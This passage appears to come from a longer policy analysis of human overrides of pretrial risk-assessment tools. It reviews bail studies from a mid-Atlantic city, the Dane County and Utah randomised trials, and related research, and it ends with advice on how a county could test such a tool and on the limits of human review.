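*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measures the quality of overrides using 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large, unnamed mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 has the same main results.

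Judges in this city receive a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. The tool recommends detention for defendants who score 6 for new arrest, about 16% of cases, and release for everyone else, sometimes with regular check-ins. The report also contains facts that the tool does not use. In one example, the tool recommended release for a homeless defendant charged with endangering children, but a pretrial officer advised the judge to override it, citing signs of mental illness and a threat to others.

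Judges usually decide from this report before the hearing, which is held by video and generally lasts less than five minutes, so the researchers could read most of what the judge knew.

The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% of all recommendations. The tool still influenced their decisions. Their release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention.

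### A formula for the quality of overrides

The measure compares each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate:

D = M − A(R)

R is the share of defendants the judge releases, and M is the share of those released who commit misconduct. A(R) is what M would have been if the tool had released the same number of defendants, starting with the lowest risk scores. The judge's overrides did better than the tool if D is negative and worse if D is positive.

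Two hypothetical judges each hear 100 similar defendants and release 80. If either released everyone, 20 defendants would commit misconduct. Each judge jails ten people the tool would release and releases ten it would jail.

| | Skilled judge | Unskilled judge |
|---|---|---|
| Misconduct if the tool picks the 80 | 12 | 12 |
| Prevented by jailing ten people the tool would release | −4 | −1 |
| Added by releasing ten people the tool would jail | +2 | +5 |
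| Misconduct among the judge's 80 | 10 | 16 |
| M | 12.5% | 20% |
| A(80%) | 15% | 15% |
| D | −2.5 points | +5 points |

The unskilled judge does no better than a lottery, which would also release people with an average misconduct rate of 20%.

The measure doesn't penalise a judge just for being strict. If a third judge releases only the 70 people with the lowest scores, she overrides the tool's advice to release ten others. But D is zero, because the formula compares her with the tool at a release rate of 70%, where the tool would release the same 70 people.

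### Estimating what the tool would have achieved

A researcher can observe M directly but not A(R), because the tool would have released some people whom the judge jailed, and no one knows how they would have behaved if released. This is called the selective labels problem. Kleinberg and colleagues, studying New York, filled in the missing outcomes with those of released people who had similar records. Angelova and colleagues instead used the differences between judges.

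The city's bail court never closes, and judges rotate through its shifts. As in New York, people arrested at the same time and place get a judge almost at random.

In the invented example, the tool would release the 80 people with the lowest scores. Suppose one judge releases 85% of people like these, and 13.5% of those released commit misconduct. A more lenient judge releases 90%, with 14% misconduct, and the most lenient releases 95%, with 14.5%. The misconduct rate rises by half a point for every 5-point increase in the release rate, so it should be 15% for a judge who released all of them, which is A(80%). The researchers repeated this at many score cutoffs to find the tool's misconduct rate at each judge's release rate.

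This method assumes that the line continues in the same way up to 100%, but not that two people with the same record are equally risky. The main result barely changed when the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or the worst about everybody else. Without the near-random assignment, best-case and worst-case assumptions would have shown only that somewhere between 0% and 98% of judges were doing worse than the tool.

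### Most judges did worse than the tool

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the tool would have done at the same release rate, and 10% did better. On average, overrides raised the misconduct rate among released people by 2.4 percentage points. By a rough calculation, the judges released 83 of every 100 people arrested, and 13 of those released committed misconduct. If the judges had followed the tool and released the same number, about 11 would have committed misconduct.

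The margin of error on the 90% is about 12 points either way. Most judges therefore clearly did worse than the tool, but the share who beat it could be anywhere from close to zero to a fifth.

The researchers also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than a lottery, but this figure is much less certain, with a margin of error of about 28 points. It depends on an estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct if judges released everyone, compared with 15.9% of those they did release. Together, these figures imply that jailed defendants were safer than released ones, and that only about 9% of them would have committed misconduct if released. But the 14.7% has a margin of error of about 2 points, so the jailed group's rate could be anywhere from roughly zero to 20%.

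Angelova and colleagues point out that the city could release everybody and have a lower misconduct rate among those released than it had with its judges. The number of incidents would still rise, from about 13 to about 15 for every 100 people, because 17 more of them would be free.

The study doesn't show whether these judges would have done even worse without the tool. Finding that out requires comparing them with judges who don't have the tool, as in the randomised trial in Wisconsin.

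### What the better judges did differently

The better judges did not override less often, and they did not differ significantly from the others in experience, gender, race, political party or legal training. The one significant difference was that former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges. Performance was fairly stable, as judges' results in the first and second halves of their cases had a correlation of 0.64 after adjustment for chance.

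The estimates are too noisy to classify individual judges with confidence. The researchers called a judge "low-skill" if she had at least a 90% chance of being worse than the tool, and "high-skill" otherwise, so the high-skill group may include some judges who were slightly worse than the tool. Still, the high-skill judges as a group beat the tool by 1.5 points, while the low-skill judges trailed it by 3.5.

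High-skill and low-skill judges used the facts in the tool's formula in much the same way. To see what else mattered, the researchers used those facts to model each group's usual decisions, much as Kleinberg and colleagues had done in New York. High-skill judges got better results when they departed from their usual pattern, which suggests that they had noticed something useful, while low-skill judges got worse results. Kleinberg and colleagues had concluded that such departures were mostly noise, which appears true of most judges in this city but not all.

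Low-skill judges were more reluctant than high-skill judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, though neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult, even though that charge did predict misconduct. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, high-skill judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and ability to pay, and less on race.

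High-skill judges also set cash bail less often and were more likely to order supervision or drug and alcohol conditions. If those conditions reduced misconduct, some of these judges' measured advantage came from the conditions rather than from better predictions about whom to release, because the formula counts both as skill.

The researchers also looked at how judges' decisions changed after they heard the case of someone arrested for a killing or another serious violent felony while awaiting trial. Usually a different judge had released that person, so the case gave little information about the next defendant. Yet over the following four shifts, low-skill judges released other defendants 5.6 percentage points less often. The chart in *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the study, shows the largest drop,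 about 12 points, two shifts after the case. High-skill judges' release rates hardly changed. Across all judges, release rates fell 10 points for non-white defendants and less than 1 point for white defendants, and the misconduct rate among released defendants stayed about the same.

Angelova and colleagues interpret this as a mistake about risk, in which a vivid case makes other defendants seem more dangerous. Albright notes that blame could also explain it, because a shocking crime draws attention to lenient judges and makes leniency riskier for them. The return to normal by the fourth shift fits either account, since both memories and news coverage fade. Blame would still not explain why only some judges reacted, although by a rough calculation the difference between the two groups is only borderline significant.

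Elections give better evidence that blame influences judges' decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that bail judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before a competitive partisan election, then soon returned to normal. An approaching election exposes a judge to more criticism but is unlikely to change what she knows about her defendants. The extra compliance put more people in jail but hardly changed misconduct.

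### Judges with other aims

The strongest objection to the formula, which the New York simulation also faced, is that it treats misconduct as the only thing a judge should care about. By this measure, a judge looks unskilled if she knowingly releases a risky 19-year-old to spare him jail and detains a safer 45-year-old man instead. If 90% of judges were like her, the study would have measured a disagreement about values rather than a lack of skill.

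Angelova and colleagues first reply that the law gives bail judges in this city only one aim. Judges may consider a fact about a defendant only if it bears on the risk of misconduct, and the city tells them so explicitly. A judge who spares the 19-year-old for any other reason has therefore failed by the legal standard, even if she understood his risk. The researchers accept that they couldn't then attribute her poor result to bad prediction alone.

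The researchers also tested whether other aims could explain the judges' poor results. Judges might care more about violence than about missed court dates, so the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. By that measure, 91% of judges did worse than the tool. A trade-off between accuracy and racial fairness is unlikely to explain the results. About a third of judges produced smaller racial gaps than the tool among people with the same chance of misconduct, but the more accurate judges also tended to be fairer.

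The test most relevant to the 19-year-old compares judges with the tool within groups defined by age, race, education or seriousness of the charge. If a judge departs from the tool only by being lenient toward the young, she should rank defendants within each age group as well as the tool does. But in every group tested, at least 74% of judges still did worse than the tool.

This is a good answer for aims that follow one recorded trait. It is weaker for a judge who wants to keep parents with their children or workers in their jobs, since such people can be of any age or race. The journal version of Rambachan's paper (2024) instead derives a statistical test for systematic prediction mistakes. A judge fails the test only if no plausible set of preferences could have led someone who predicted risk accurately to make the same decisions. This standard is more lenient, which is one reason why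 the share of New York judges it identified as making systematic mistakes, at least 20%, is so much lower than 90%. The two figures also measure different things, because a judge can do worse than the tool through random noise without making any systematic mistake.

Angelova and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits bail better than sentencing, where judges may legally pursue several aims. Applied to sentencing in Virginia, the method would have counted leniency toward young defendants as poor prediction.

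Outcomes can also make overrides look better than they are. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) studied parole officers in Georgia, who can supervise people more strictly or more loosely than a risk score recommends. Among 8,352 people with scores near a cutoff, officers chose a stricter level for 1,254 and a looser one for 941. Stricter overrides reduced new arrests within three years, and looser ones had no significant effect.

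A stricter override gives a person more supervision, which might have reduced arrests whoever the officer had picked, so the result may not reflect good judgement by these officers. To show that officers chose well, a study would have to compare their choices with those of a tool that assigned the same number of intensive supervision places by score, as Angelova and colleagues did for release decisions. The Georgia result also relies on parolees being assigned to officers at random, which Assamidanov and Powell say often doesn't happen.

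### Which reason fits each place

In Kentucky, the best-supported explanation for the overrides is that judges wanted to avoid blame. They set cash bail less often once the law recommended release, though they knew little more about the defendants than before. Nobody has measured how well judges predicted outcomes in the cases where they still overrode the recommendation.

The evidence from Virginia mainly suggests that judges had another aim, leniency toward young defendants. Their comments about the sex offender tool suggest that some also worried about being blamed.

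The best evidence that officials had information the tool lacked comes from Allegheny County, where hotline staff often investigated families whose scores were wrongly low. Their decisions to close high-scoring reports about teenagers seem to reflect a different view of what the hotline is for, more than extra information.

Prediction errors surely happened in all three places, but the evidence of them is much better in the mid-Atlantic city. We can't assume its 90% figure applies to hotline staff who could look up a family's full history. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say there is limited evidence on when overrides improve or worsen decisions.

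### Limits on overriding

The simplest way for an agency to limit overrides is to make each one take more effort, by asking for a written reason or a supervisor's approval. Stevenson and Doleac argue that recommendations are unlikely to bring about reform unless judges face a meaningful penalty for departing from them. Judges in Kentucky faced little penalty, since they could explain an override in two words.

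Requiring more detailed written reasons discourages overrides, but not necessarily the bad ones. A judge who wrongly believes that a man is dangerous can write a page about it as sincerely as a judge who is right. The paperwork may instead deter officials who are busy or only fairly sure. Written reasons are more useful if the court later checks them against outcomes. If people released because "family will bring him to court" show up, and people released because "seems remorseful" often don't, judges can learn which reasons to trust. Angelova and colleagues similarly suggest giving judges regular feedback about the released people who later committed misconduct.

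An agency could also cap the number of overrides. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, work out how an official should use a limited number of them. In their model, a caseworker has K overrides to use over T periods. In each period, she has one housing place and two households. The place goes by default to the household in greater need, but she can use an override to give it to the other household when that household would benefit more.

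The best strategy is to override only if the gain today is at least as large as the value of saving the override for later. With one override and two periods, that value is the expected gain in the second period. Suppose that half the time the default is already right and an override gains nothing. The other half of the time, an override gains either 2 or 10 units of welfare, with equal probability. The expected gain is half of 6, or 3, so she should use the override today for a gain of 10 but save it if the gain is only 2.

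Now suppose the possible gains are 5 and 7. The expected gain is still 3, but both gains are larger than that, so she should override at the first useful opportunity. Pokharel and colleagues prove for a broad class of cases that how often the official should override depends on the shape of the distribution of gains. Their overall size makes no difference, because multiplying every gain by 100 also multiplies the value of waiting by 100. Officials should save their overrides if most would help a little and a few would prevent a disaster, but use them early if all would help about equally.

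Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records of homeless services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers there had no algorithm and no formal cap. The researchers inferred a default from the caseworkers' usual placements and counted departures from it as overrides. When more people had recently left transitional housing, caseworkers were less likely to send a household to a basic shelter against the default. The odds of an override were also about 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, though the researchers say staffing or the mix of cases left over from the weekend could explain this.

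These records suggest that scarcity affects how people use discretion, but they don't show that a cap improves decisions. The model assumes that the official knows exactly how much good an override would do. A judge who misjudges risk would save her overrides for the cases she feels most strongly about, and those may be her worst decisions if she has just heard about a killing. In the mid-Atlantic city, high-skill and low-skill judges overrode about equally often, so a uniform cap would have restricted both groups similarly.

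A court would also face a fairness problem. Under the best strategy, the threshold for an override depends on how many are left and how much time remains. Suppose Reed's judge gets 20 overrides a year and thinks cash bail would make him slightly more likely to come to court. In January she would save the override and release him, as the tool recommends. In late December, with three overrides left, she would set bail at $1,000. A housing agency already turns people away when its places run out, but a court would find it hard to explain to Reed that he had to pay because he was arrested in December instead of January.

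## Testing the person and the tool together, 2020 to 2026

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, Dane County, Wisconsin, hid the score from judges in a random half of cases. This created a comparison group of cases decided without the tool, which the study of bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city lacked.

### The Dane County trial

The county used the Public Safety Assessment, the tool that scored Reed, with a local policy that turned the scores into a recommendation. The main choice was between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the defendant go home on a signed promise to return. Wisconsin has no commercial bail bond companies, so defendants who get cash bail must deposit the full amount with the court.

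A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived, and court staff calculated scores for all of them. The judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history they were based on only for even-numbered cases. Only the clerk knew which number came next, so a prosecutor couldn't time a charge to get or avoid a printout. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes added details such as the defendant's job or family ties.

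*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) lists other changes that Dane County made around the same time. The county shortened the wait between arrest and first hearing, offered text-message reminders of court dates more widely, and issued more citations in place of arrests. A before-and-after study like the one in Kentucky could not have separated the effects of these changes from the effect of the tool. In Dane County, the changes applied to both odd- and even-numbered cases.

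Imai and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests from the first 12 months. The percentages below come from the counts they published.

| Decision or outcome | Judge without the tool (943 cases) | Judge with the tool (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Cash bail under $1,000 | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| Cash bail of $1,000 or more | 11.2% | 11.9% |
| Missed court | 29.3% | 29.7% |
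| New arrest | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New arrest for violence | 5.2% | 6.3% |

All of these differences could easily be due to chance. By a rough calculation, the margin of error is about 4 points for missed court dates and new arrests, and about 2 points for violence.

The judges did not ignore the printout. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) breaks down the same cases by the tool's recommendation.

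| Recommendation | Judge agrees without seeing it | Judge agrees after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| All cases | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Judges who saw the tool's recommendation gave more signature bonds where it recommended one and more cash bail where it recommended that. The two shifts cancelled out, and judges granted 705 signature bonds in each group. Virginia's sentencing tool had a similar effect.

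Judges who had not seen the tool's recommendations agreed with 70% of them, and seeing them raised agreement by less than 6 percentage points. The 70% figure comes from a table by Ben-Michael and colleagues, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi instead report it as the rate at which judges with the tool followed it.

### The final results

Greiner and colleagues warned in 2020 that they had only about a fifth of the eventual data and that it was too early to judge the tool. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) summarize the final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. These results cover all 30 months and follow each case for up to two years.

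With more cases, the effect on decisions was clearer. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of new arrest, 58% got a signature bond when the judge had no printout, compared with 45% when the judge had one. Bail of $500 or less accounted for 11 of those 13 percentage points. But 28% of all defendants in the group with the tool were arrested again, compared with 27% in the group without it. The researchers also found no significant difference in violence, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

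The trial could have missed an improvement of a point or two in new arrests. Ben-Michael and colleagues say that the 1,891 early cases were around 40% of those in the trial, so the full trial had perhaps 4,700. With that many cases, the margin of error on new arrests is about 2.5 points either way. The trial is therefore strong evidence against gains as large as those in the New York simulation.

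Danser and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call best guesses. One is that the tool ranked people poorly in Dane County. Defendants with high scores for missing court missed it only a little more often than those with low scores. In Kentucky, the same tool had separated groups that missed court at rates of 6% and 30%. This comparison includes only people released from jail at some point, so it may make the tool look weaker than it is.

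The other explanation is that bail made little difference to defendants' behavior. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave after a signature bond but not after low cash bail. If that is right, even a large change in decisions would hardly affect outcomes. For every 100 people with a score of 5, the printout led judges to set cash bail for 13 more. If 5% of those 13 respond to bail, the additional cash bail prevents 0.65 incidents.

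The 5% estimate is less certain than the trial's results because nobody randomised bail. Imai and colleagues' method for such estimates assumes that the data include everything relevant that the judge knew, but they acknowledge that a judge may have heard about a job or family that the data leave out. Bail also seems to matter more in some places than in others. When Kentucky replaced cash bail with automatic release for minor charges, 12% of the people who would otherwise have come to court missed a date.

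One result from the first year's data was more encouraging. The type and amount of bail varied much less among cases with a printout than among those without. If this means similar defendants were treated more alike, the decisions were fairer even without a fall in crime. It would also be consistent with the hope that a tool can reduce some of the random variation in judges' decisions.

### Judge alone, judge with the tool, tool alone

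Ben-Michael and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error a judge can make. A mistaken release is a signature bond for somebody who then misses court or commits a crime. A needless bail is cash bail for somebody who would have done neither on a signature bond. Because of selective labels, the data show only the mistaken releases.

Random assignment gets around this when the comparison is between judges with and without the tool. The two groups of defendants are alike, so they contain about the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. If judges with the tool give signature bonds to more of these people, they must be giving cash bail to fewer. The researcher can therefore calculate the change in needless bails without knowing how many there were:

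Change in total error = change in mistaken releases − w × change in correct releases

Here w is how bad a needless bail is compared with a mistaken release. In Imai and colleagues' counts for new arrests, mistaken releases were 22.4% of all cases without the tool and 21.3% with it, and correct releases were 52.4% and 53.1%. If both errors are equally bad (w = 1), total error fell by about 1.7 points. By a rough calculation the margin of error is 7 points, so this is no evidence of an improvement. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for defendants' characteristics, used updated data and found no significant change in errors for any of the three outcomes. They also found no sign that judges who saw the recommendation were better at choosing when to depart from it.

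The method assumes that the printout affected defendants only through the judge's decision. Lawyers on both sides received it too, so a defence lawyer might have warned a client about a high score, but this is unlikely to have changed much.

Comparing a judge with the tool alone is harder, since the tool never decided a case. Suppose a judge decides 100 cases and the tool's recommendation differs in 29, which is close to the real rate. In 20 of those 29, the tool recommends cash bail and the judge grants a signature bond. Of these 20 people, whose outcomes are known, 5 are arrested again and 15 are not. Following the tool would have avoided 5 mistaken releases but imposed needless cash bail on 15 people, a net increase of 10 errors.

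In the other 9 cases the tool recommends a signature bond and the judge sets cash bail, so nobody knows what these people would have done on a signature bond. If all 9 would have behaved well, the judge set bail needlessly each time, but the tool still makes 1 more error than the judge overall. If all 9 would have been arrested, the tool makes 19 more. The tool therefore makes more errors than the judge either way, though the data don't show how many more within this range. Cases where the two agree don't affect the comparison, because any errors in them count against both.

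In the real data, the tool alone would have produced substantially more needless bails than the judges did, particularly for non-white defendants, and it would not clearly have reduced mistaken releases. The overall comparison depends on w, which is how bad a needless bail is relative to a mistaken release. The judges were better if w is at least 1.63 for missed court dates, or at least 0.35 for violent crime. The researchers tried values of w from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the evidence favoured the tool.

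The result for violence partly reflects how rare new arrests for violence were. Only about 5% of defendants had one, while the tool recommended cash bail for 36%, often because of other risks. If violence is the only outcome that counts, nearly all of those recommendations are errors.

These findings seem to contradict those from the mid-Atlantic city, where 90% of judges did worse than the tool, but the two studies tested different things. The mid-Atlantic study compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate, so it tested only how the tool ranked defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations as Dane County had written them. The county's policy recommended cash bail for 36% of defendants and judges set it for 25%, so the tool may have done worse because of where the county put the cutoff. The county could move the cutoff without changing the scores.

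Ben-Michael and colleagues looked for the best rule for deciding when to show judges the printout. They found that judges should see it only when both scores are fairly high and the tool also flags a risk of violence. Even this rule would have reduced errors by only about one percentage point.

### Testing a model that no judge has used

Researchers can apply the same method to a tool that was not part of the trial, because the method needs only the tool's recommendation for each case. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave Llama 3, a language model, the facts that the Public Safety Assessment uses and asked it to recommend either release or cash bail. Its recommendations were harsher than the judges' decisions, and following them would have led to unnecessary cash bail in many more cases.

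This result is weak evidence about current language models, which are far more capable than Llama 3. Llama 3 also saw only the checklist facts, not the police account that the judges read. Repeating the test with a newer model would take little time or money, and it might beat the judges.

But that would still be a test of the model alone. The judges in the trial never saw Llama 3's answers, so the data can't show how often, or in which cases, they would have followed those answers. To find out, a court would have to run another trial in which judges see them.

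### The same tool in Utah

Some of the Dane County researchers ran a similar trial in four Utah counties. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 first arrests there. The researchers again tested the Public Safety Assessment, but this time randomised by defendant, so a person arrested twice stayed in the same group. Utah judges made the first bail decision from paperwork, without a hearing.

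In Utah, the judges were harsher than the tool, the reverse of Dane County. When judges did not see the tool's recommendations, they set cash bail where it recommended release in 52.7% of all cases, compared with 46.1% when they did see them. Among only the cases where the tool recommended release, judges set cash bail in about 80% without seeing the recommendation and 72% after seeing it. The share of all defendants released without cash bail rose from about 18% to 24% when judges saw the recommendations.

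The rate of new arrests within two years seems to have changed little. By a rough calculation from the published table, it was about 16% without the tool and 17% with it, a difference that could be chance. In Utah, the tool made judges somewhat more lenient without clearly increasing crime, and in Dane County it left the amount of bail unchanged. Evaluating the scores alone would have missed this difference between the two places, which comes from local policies and judges' earlier practices.

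Whether the Utah result is an improvement depends on one's values. The more harmful one considers cash bail itself, the more combinations of the other values there are under which judges do better with the tool. For many combinations, it is unclear whether they do better with or without it.

Imai and colleagues use the Utah data to criticize risk scores more broadly. Suppose two men each have a 30% chance of missing court if released without bail. With bail, one man's chance would fall to 5%, because he wants his money back, while the other's would stay at 30%, because he misses court when he is drunk. They get the same score, but bail is useful only for the first. The researchers propose "triage scores", which would also account for what happens if the judge intervenes. They have not built one for courts to use. If only 5% of defendants respond to bail, as Danser and colleagues estimate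 for Dane County, finding those few would matter more than ranking everybody by risk.

### More favourable studies

Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2018), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, found larger benefits in Texas. They compared people booked into jail just before and just after a large county adopted a policy based on risk scores. Judges released more people without requiring bail money, and fewer people stayed in jail, apparently because poor defendants no longer had to pay to get out. Violent reoffending before trial did not rise, though there were signs of a small increase in other offences.

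The Texas study uses a regression discontinuity with a date as the cutoff instead of a score. This design is convincing if nothing else changed on that date, but it measures the effect only around the time of the change. Kentucky's law also looked successful in its first months, before judges gradually returned to their earlier practice. The Texas study is therefore good evidence that a score policy can get people out of jail, but weaker evidence that the effect lasts.

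A meta-analysis of 22 studies by Viljoen and colleagues (2019), which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, also found benefits, with odds ratios of 0.63 for incarceration and 0.85 for reoffending. If 40% of people would be jailed without a tool, an odds ratio of 0.63 means that about 30% would be jailed with one. That would be a bigger effect than in either trial of the Public Safety Assessment. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen and colleagues rated the overall evidence as weak.

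Evidence from Lucas County, Ohio, shows why caution is sensible. Arnold Ventures, the renamed foundation that paid for the Public Safety Assessment, published an article announcing that the share of defendants released there without having to post bail had nearly doubled since the county began using the tool. The article now carries a notice that the research behind its conclusions could not be reproduced and that an independent team has redone the analysis. The Center for Justice Innovation's *Less Jail, More Safety?* (2026) reports favourably on efforts to reduce jail numbers in Lucas County and New Orleans, but those efforts ranged from a risk tool to community treatment programmes, so their success can't be credited to the tool.

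The best evidence that risk tools benefit the people affected still comes from child protection, where the Colorado trial found fewer injured children. In courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the tools have had modest effects on decisions at most. New York City seems to fit this pattern, although the simulation had predicted large gains there. Shang (2025), in *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?*, reports that the Data Collaborative for Justice found that the city's judges do not follow their risk assessment's recommendations and are not consistent across races.

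Laboratory studies suggest that people who use a tool may still lose much of its advantage. In an experiment by Green and Chen (2019), which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, participants predicted more accurately when they saw an algorithm's recommendation but still did significantly worse than the algorithm. The participants only had to make predictions, and did not have to consider voters or whether a defendant's age justified leniency.

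### Designing a test for Reed's county

Suppose Reed's county wants to know whether its checklist is worth keeping. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi compare the evidence it would need to the stages of testing a drug. Checking that the scores predict missed court dates is like an early safety trial, comparing the scores with judges is like a medium-sized trial, and measuring what judges do with the scores is like the final large trial that tests whether patients benefit. The comparison is imperfect because a pill is the same in every hospital, while different judges used the Public Safety Assessment under different policies in Madison and Utah. A good result elsewhere is therefore a reason for Reed's county to try the tool, but the county would still need to run its own test.

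The county first needs a group of cases decided without the tool. Comparing its judges' decisions with those the tool would have made alone would not measure the tool's effect on the judges, as the dispute over racial gaps in Allegheny County showed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) suggests that randomising which decisions come with the tool's output may be the ideal trial, but notes that researchers are still working out how to design such experiments.

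Randomising by case, as Dane County did, is simple, but judges may apply what they learn from scored cases to unscored ones. Giving the tool to some judges and not others avoids this, but a county may have only five or six, so one unusually strict judge could distort the result. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) simulated other ways of assigning cases, using the Dane County data and models of how strongly judges respond to scores.

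The county should also record what judges would have decided before they see the score. In Dane County, researchers know that agreement rose by about 6 points, but not which decisions changed. If Reed's judge enters a provisional decision before seeing the score and a final one afterward, the county can find every case in which she changed her decision and see how it turned out. It can also find the cases in which she disagreed with the recommendation and kept her original decision. However, people who have written down an answer may be less willing to change it. To test for this, the county could ask for provisional decisions in only a random half of the scored cases and check whether judges follow the tool less in that half.

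Researchers have to report results separately for each kind of recommendation and each kind of case. Average use of bail in Dane County stayed the same because two opposite changes cancelled out. In Kentucky, researchers needed statewide figures as well as figures for each judge, because a racial gap could grow across the state even if no judge treated two defendants differently.

Next, the county must decide which outcomes to measure. Counting releases without bail is not enough, because many of the people released this way in Kentucky would otherwise have paid bail and gone free. The county also needs to count days in jail, missed court dates and new arrests, but detecting changes in these takes many more cases. It would need about 6,000 defendants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in missed court dates from 20% to 18%. A tool that changes one decision in 20 can change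 at most one outcome in 20, and probably far fewer, so a small county might never detect a real effect. It could still use its own trial to learn how judges' decisions changed, and rely on larger studies for how those decisions affect people.

The follow-up period should be the same for everyone and long enough for cases to close. Unfinished cases made the Public Safety Assessment look successful in Kentucky when rearrests had risen. Even data on closed cases can change as courts correct their records. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe their data as a slightly updated version of Imai and colleagues', yet the share of people who missed court fell from 29% in the earlier data to 18% in the updated data. The conclusion about the tool did not change, but a county that compared an early figure for one group with a corrected figure for another could find a large effect where there was none.

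Finally, the test should run for several years, because judges in both Kentucky and Virginia responded less as time passed. After the main trial, the county could hide the score in a random 10% of cases instead of half. With 6,000 cases a year, it could estimate the effect on release each year to within about 4 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect whether a change as large as Kentucky's initial 13 points had mostly disappeared. The county could also distinguish judges losing interest from a change in who the police arrest, which it can't do with a time trend.

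The county still has to decide how many needless bails it would accept to prevent one missed court date. It should choose that number before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to pick one that makes the tool look good.

### What human oversight assumes

Agencies often defend risk tools by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, but this is a safeguard only if that person can tell when the tool is wrong and acts on it. Hotline staff in Allegheny County did this fairly well when scores were too low, because they could look up the correct records. Judges in Dane County had other information too, but they made about as many errors with the tool as without it.

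Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested part of this assumption at a selective American university. Admissions officers read each application alongside a score from 1 to 10, based on past decisions, for how likely the applicant was to get in. The researchers built two models that were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants. For each of 19,545 applications, they chose at random which model's score the officer saw.

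An applicant's chance of admission was about the same whichever model's score the officer saw, even when the two scores were far apart. The officers in effect protected applicants from the university's arbitrary choice of model.

But if changing a score makes no difference to the decision, the officers may not be using it, in which case a good score can't help them. The experiment had no group without scores, so it can't show whether having one affected the officers in some other way, such as by changing which applications they read first. There is also no correct answer to who deserves a place, so nobody can check whether the officers were right to disregard the difference in scores.

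Lee and colleagues cite a less reassuring experiment by Sele and Chugunova, in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate. Under a rule that somebody must review every recommendation, such a person would still count as a safeguard.

Allegheny County learned how well its staff tell wrong scores from correct ones only because its software broke. An agency could test its reviewers directly by planting errors in copies of old files, asking staff to decide them as usual, and counting how many errors they catch and how many correct scores they override. Planting errors in live cases would be unethical, since a family or a defendant could suffer for it.
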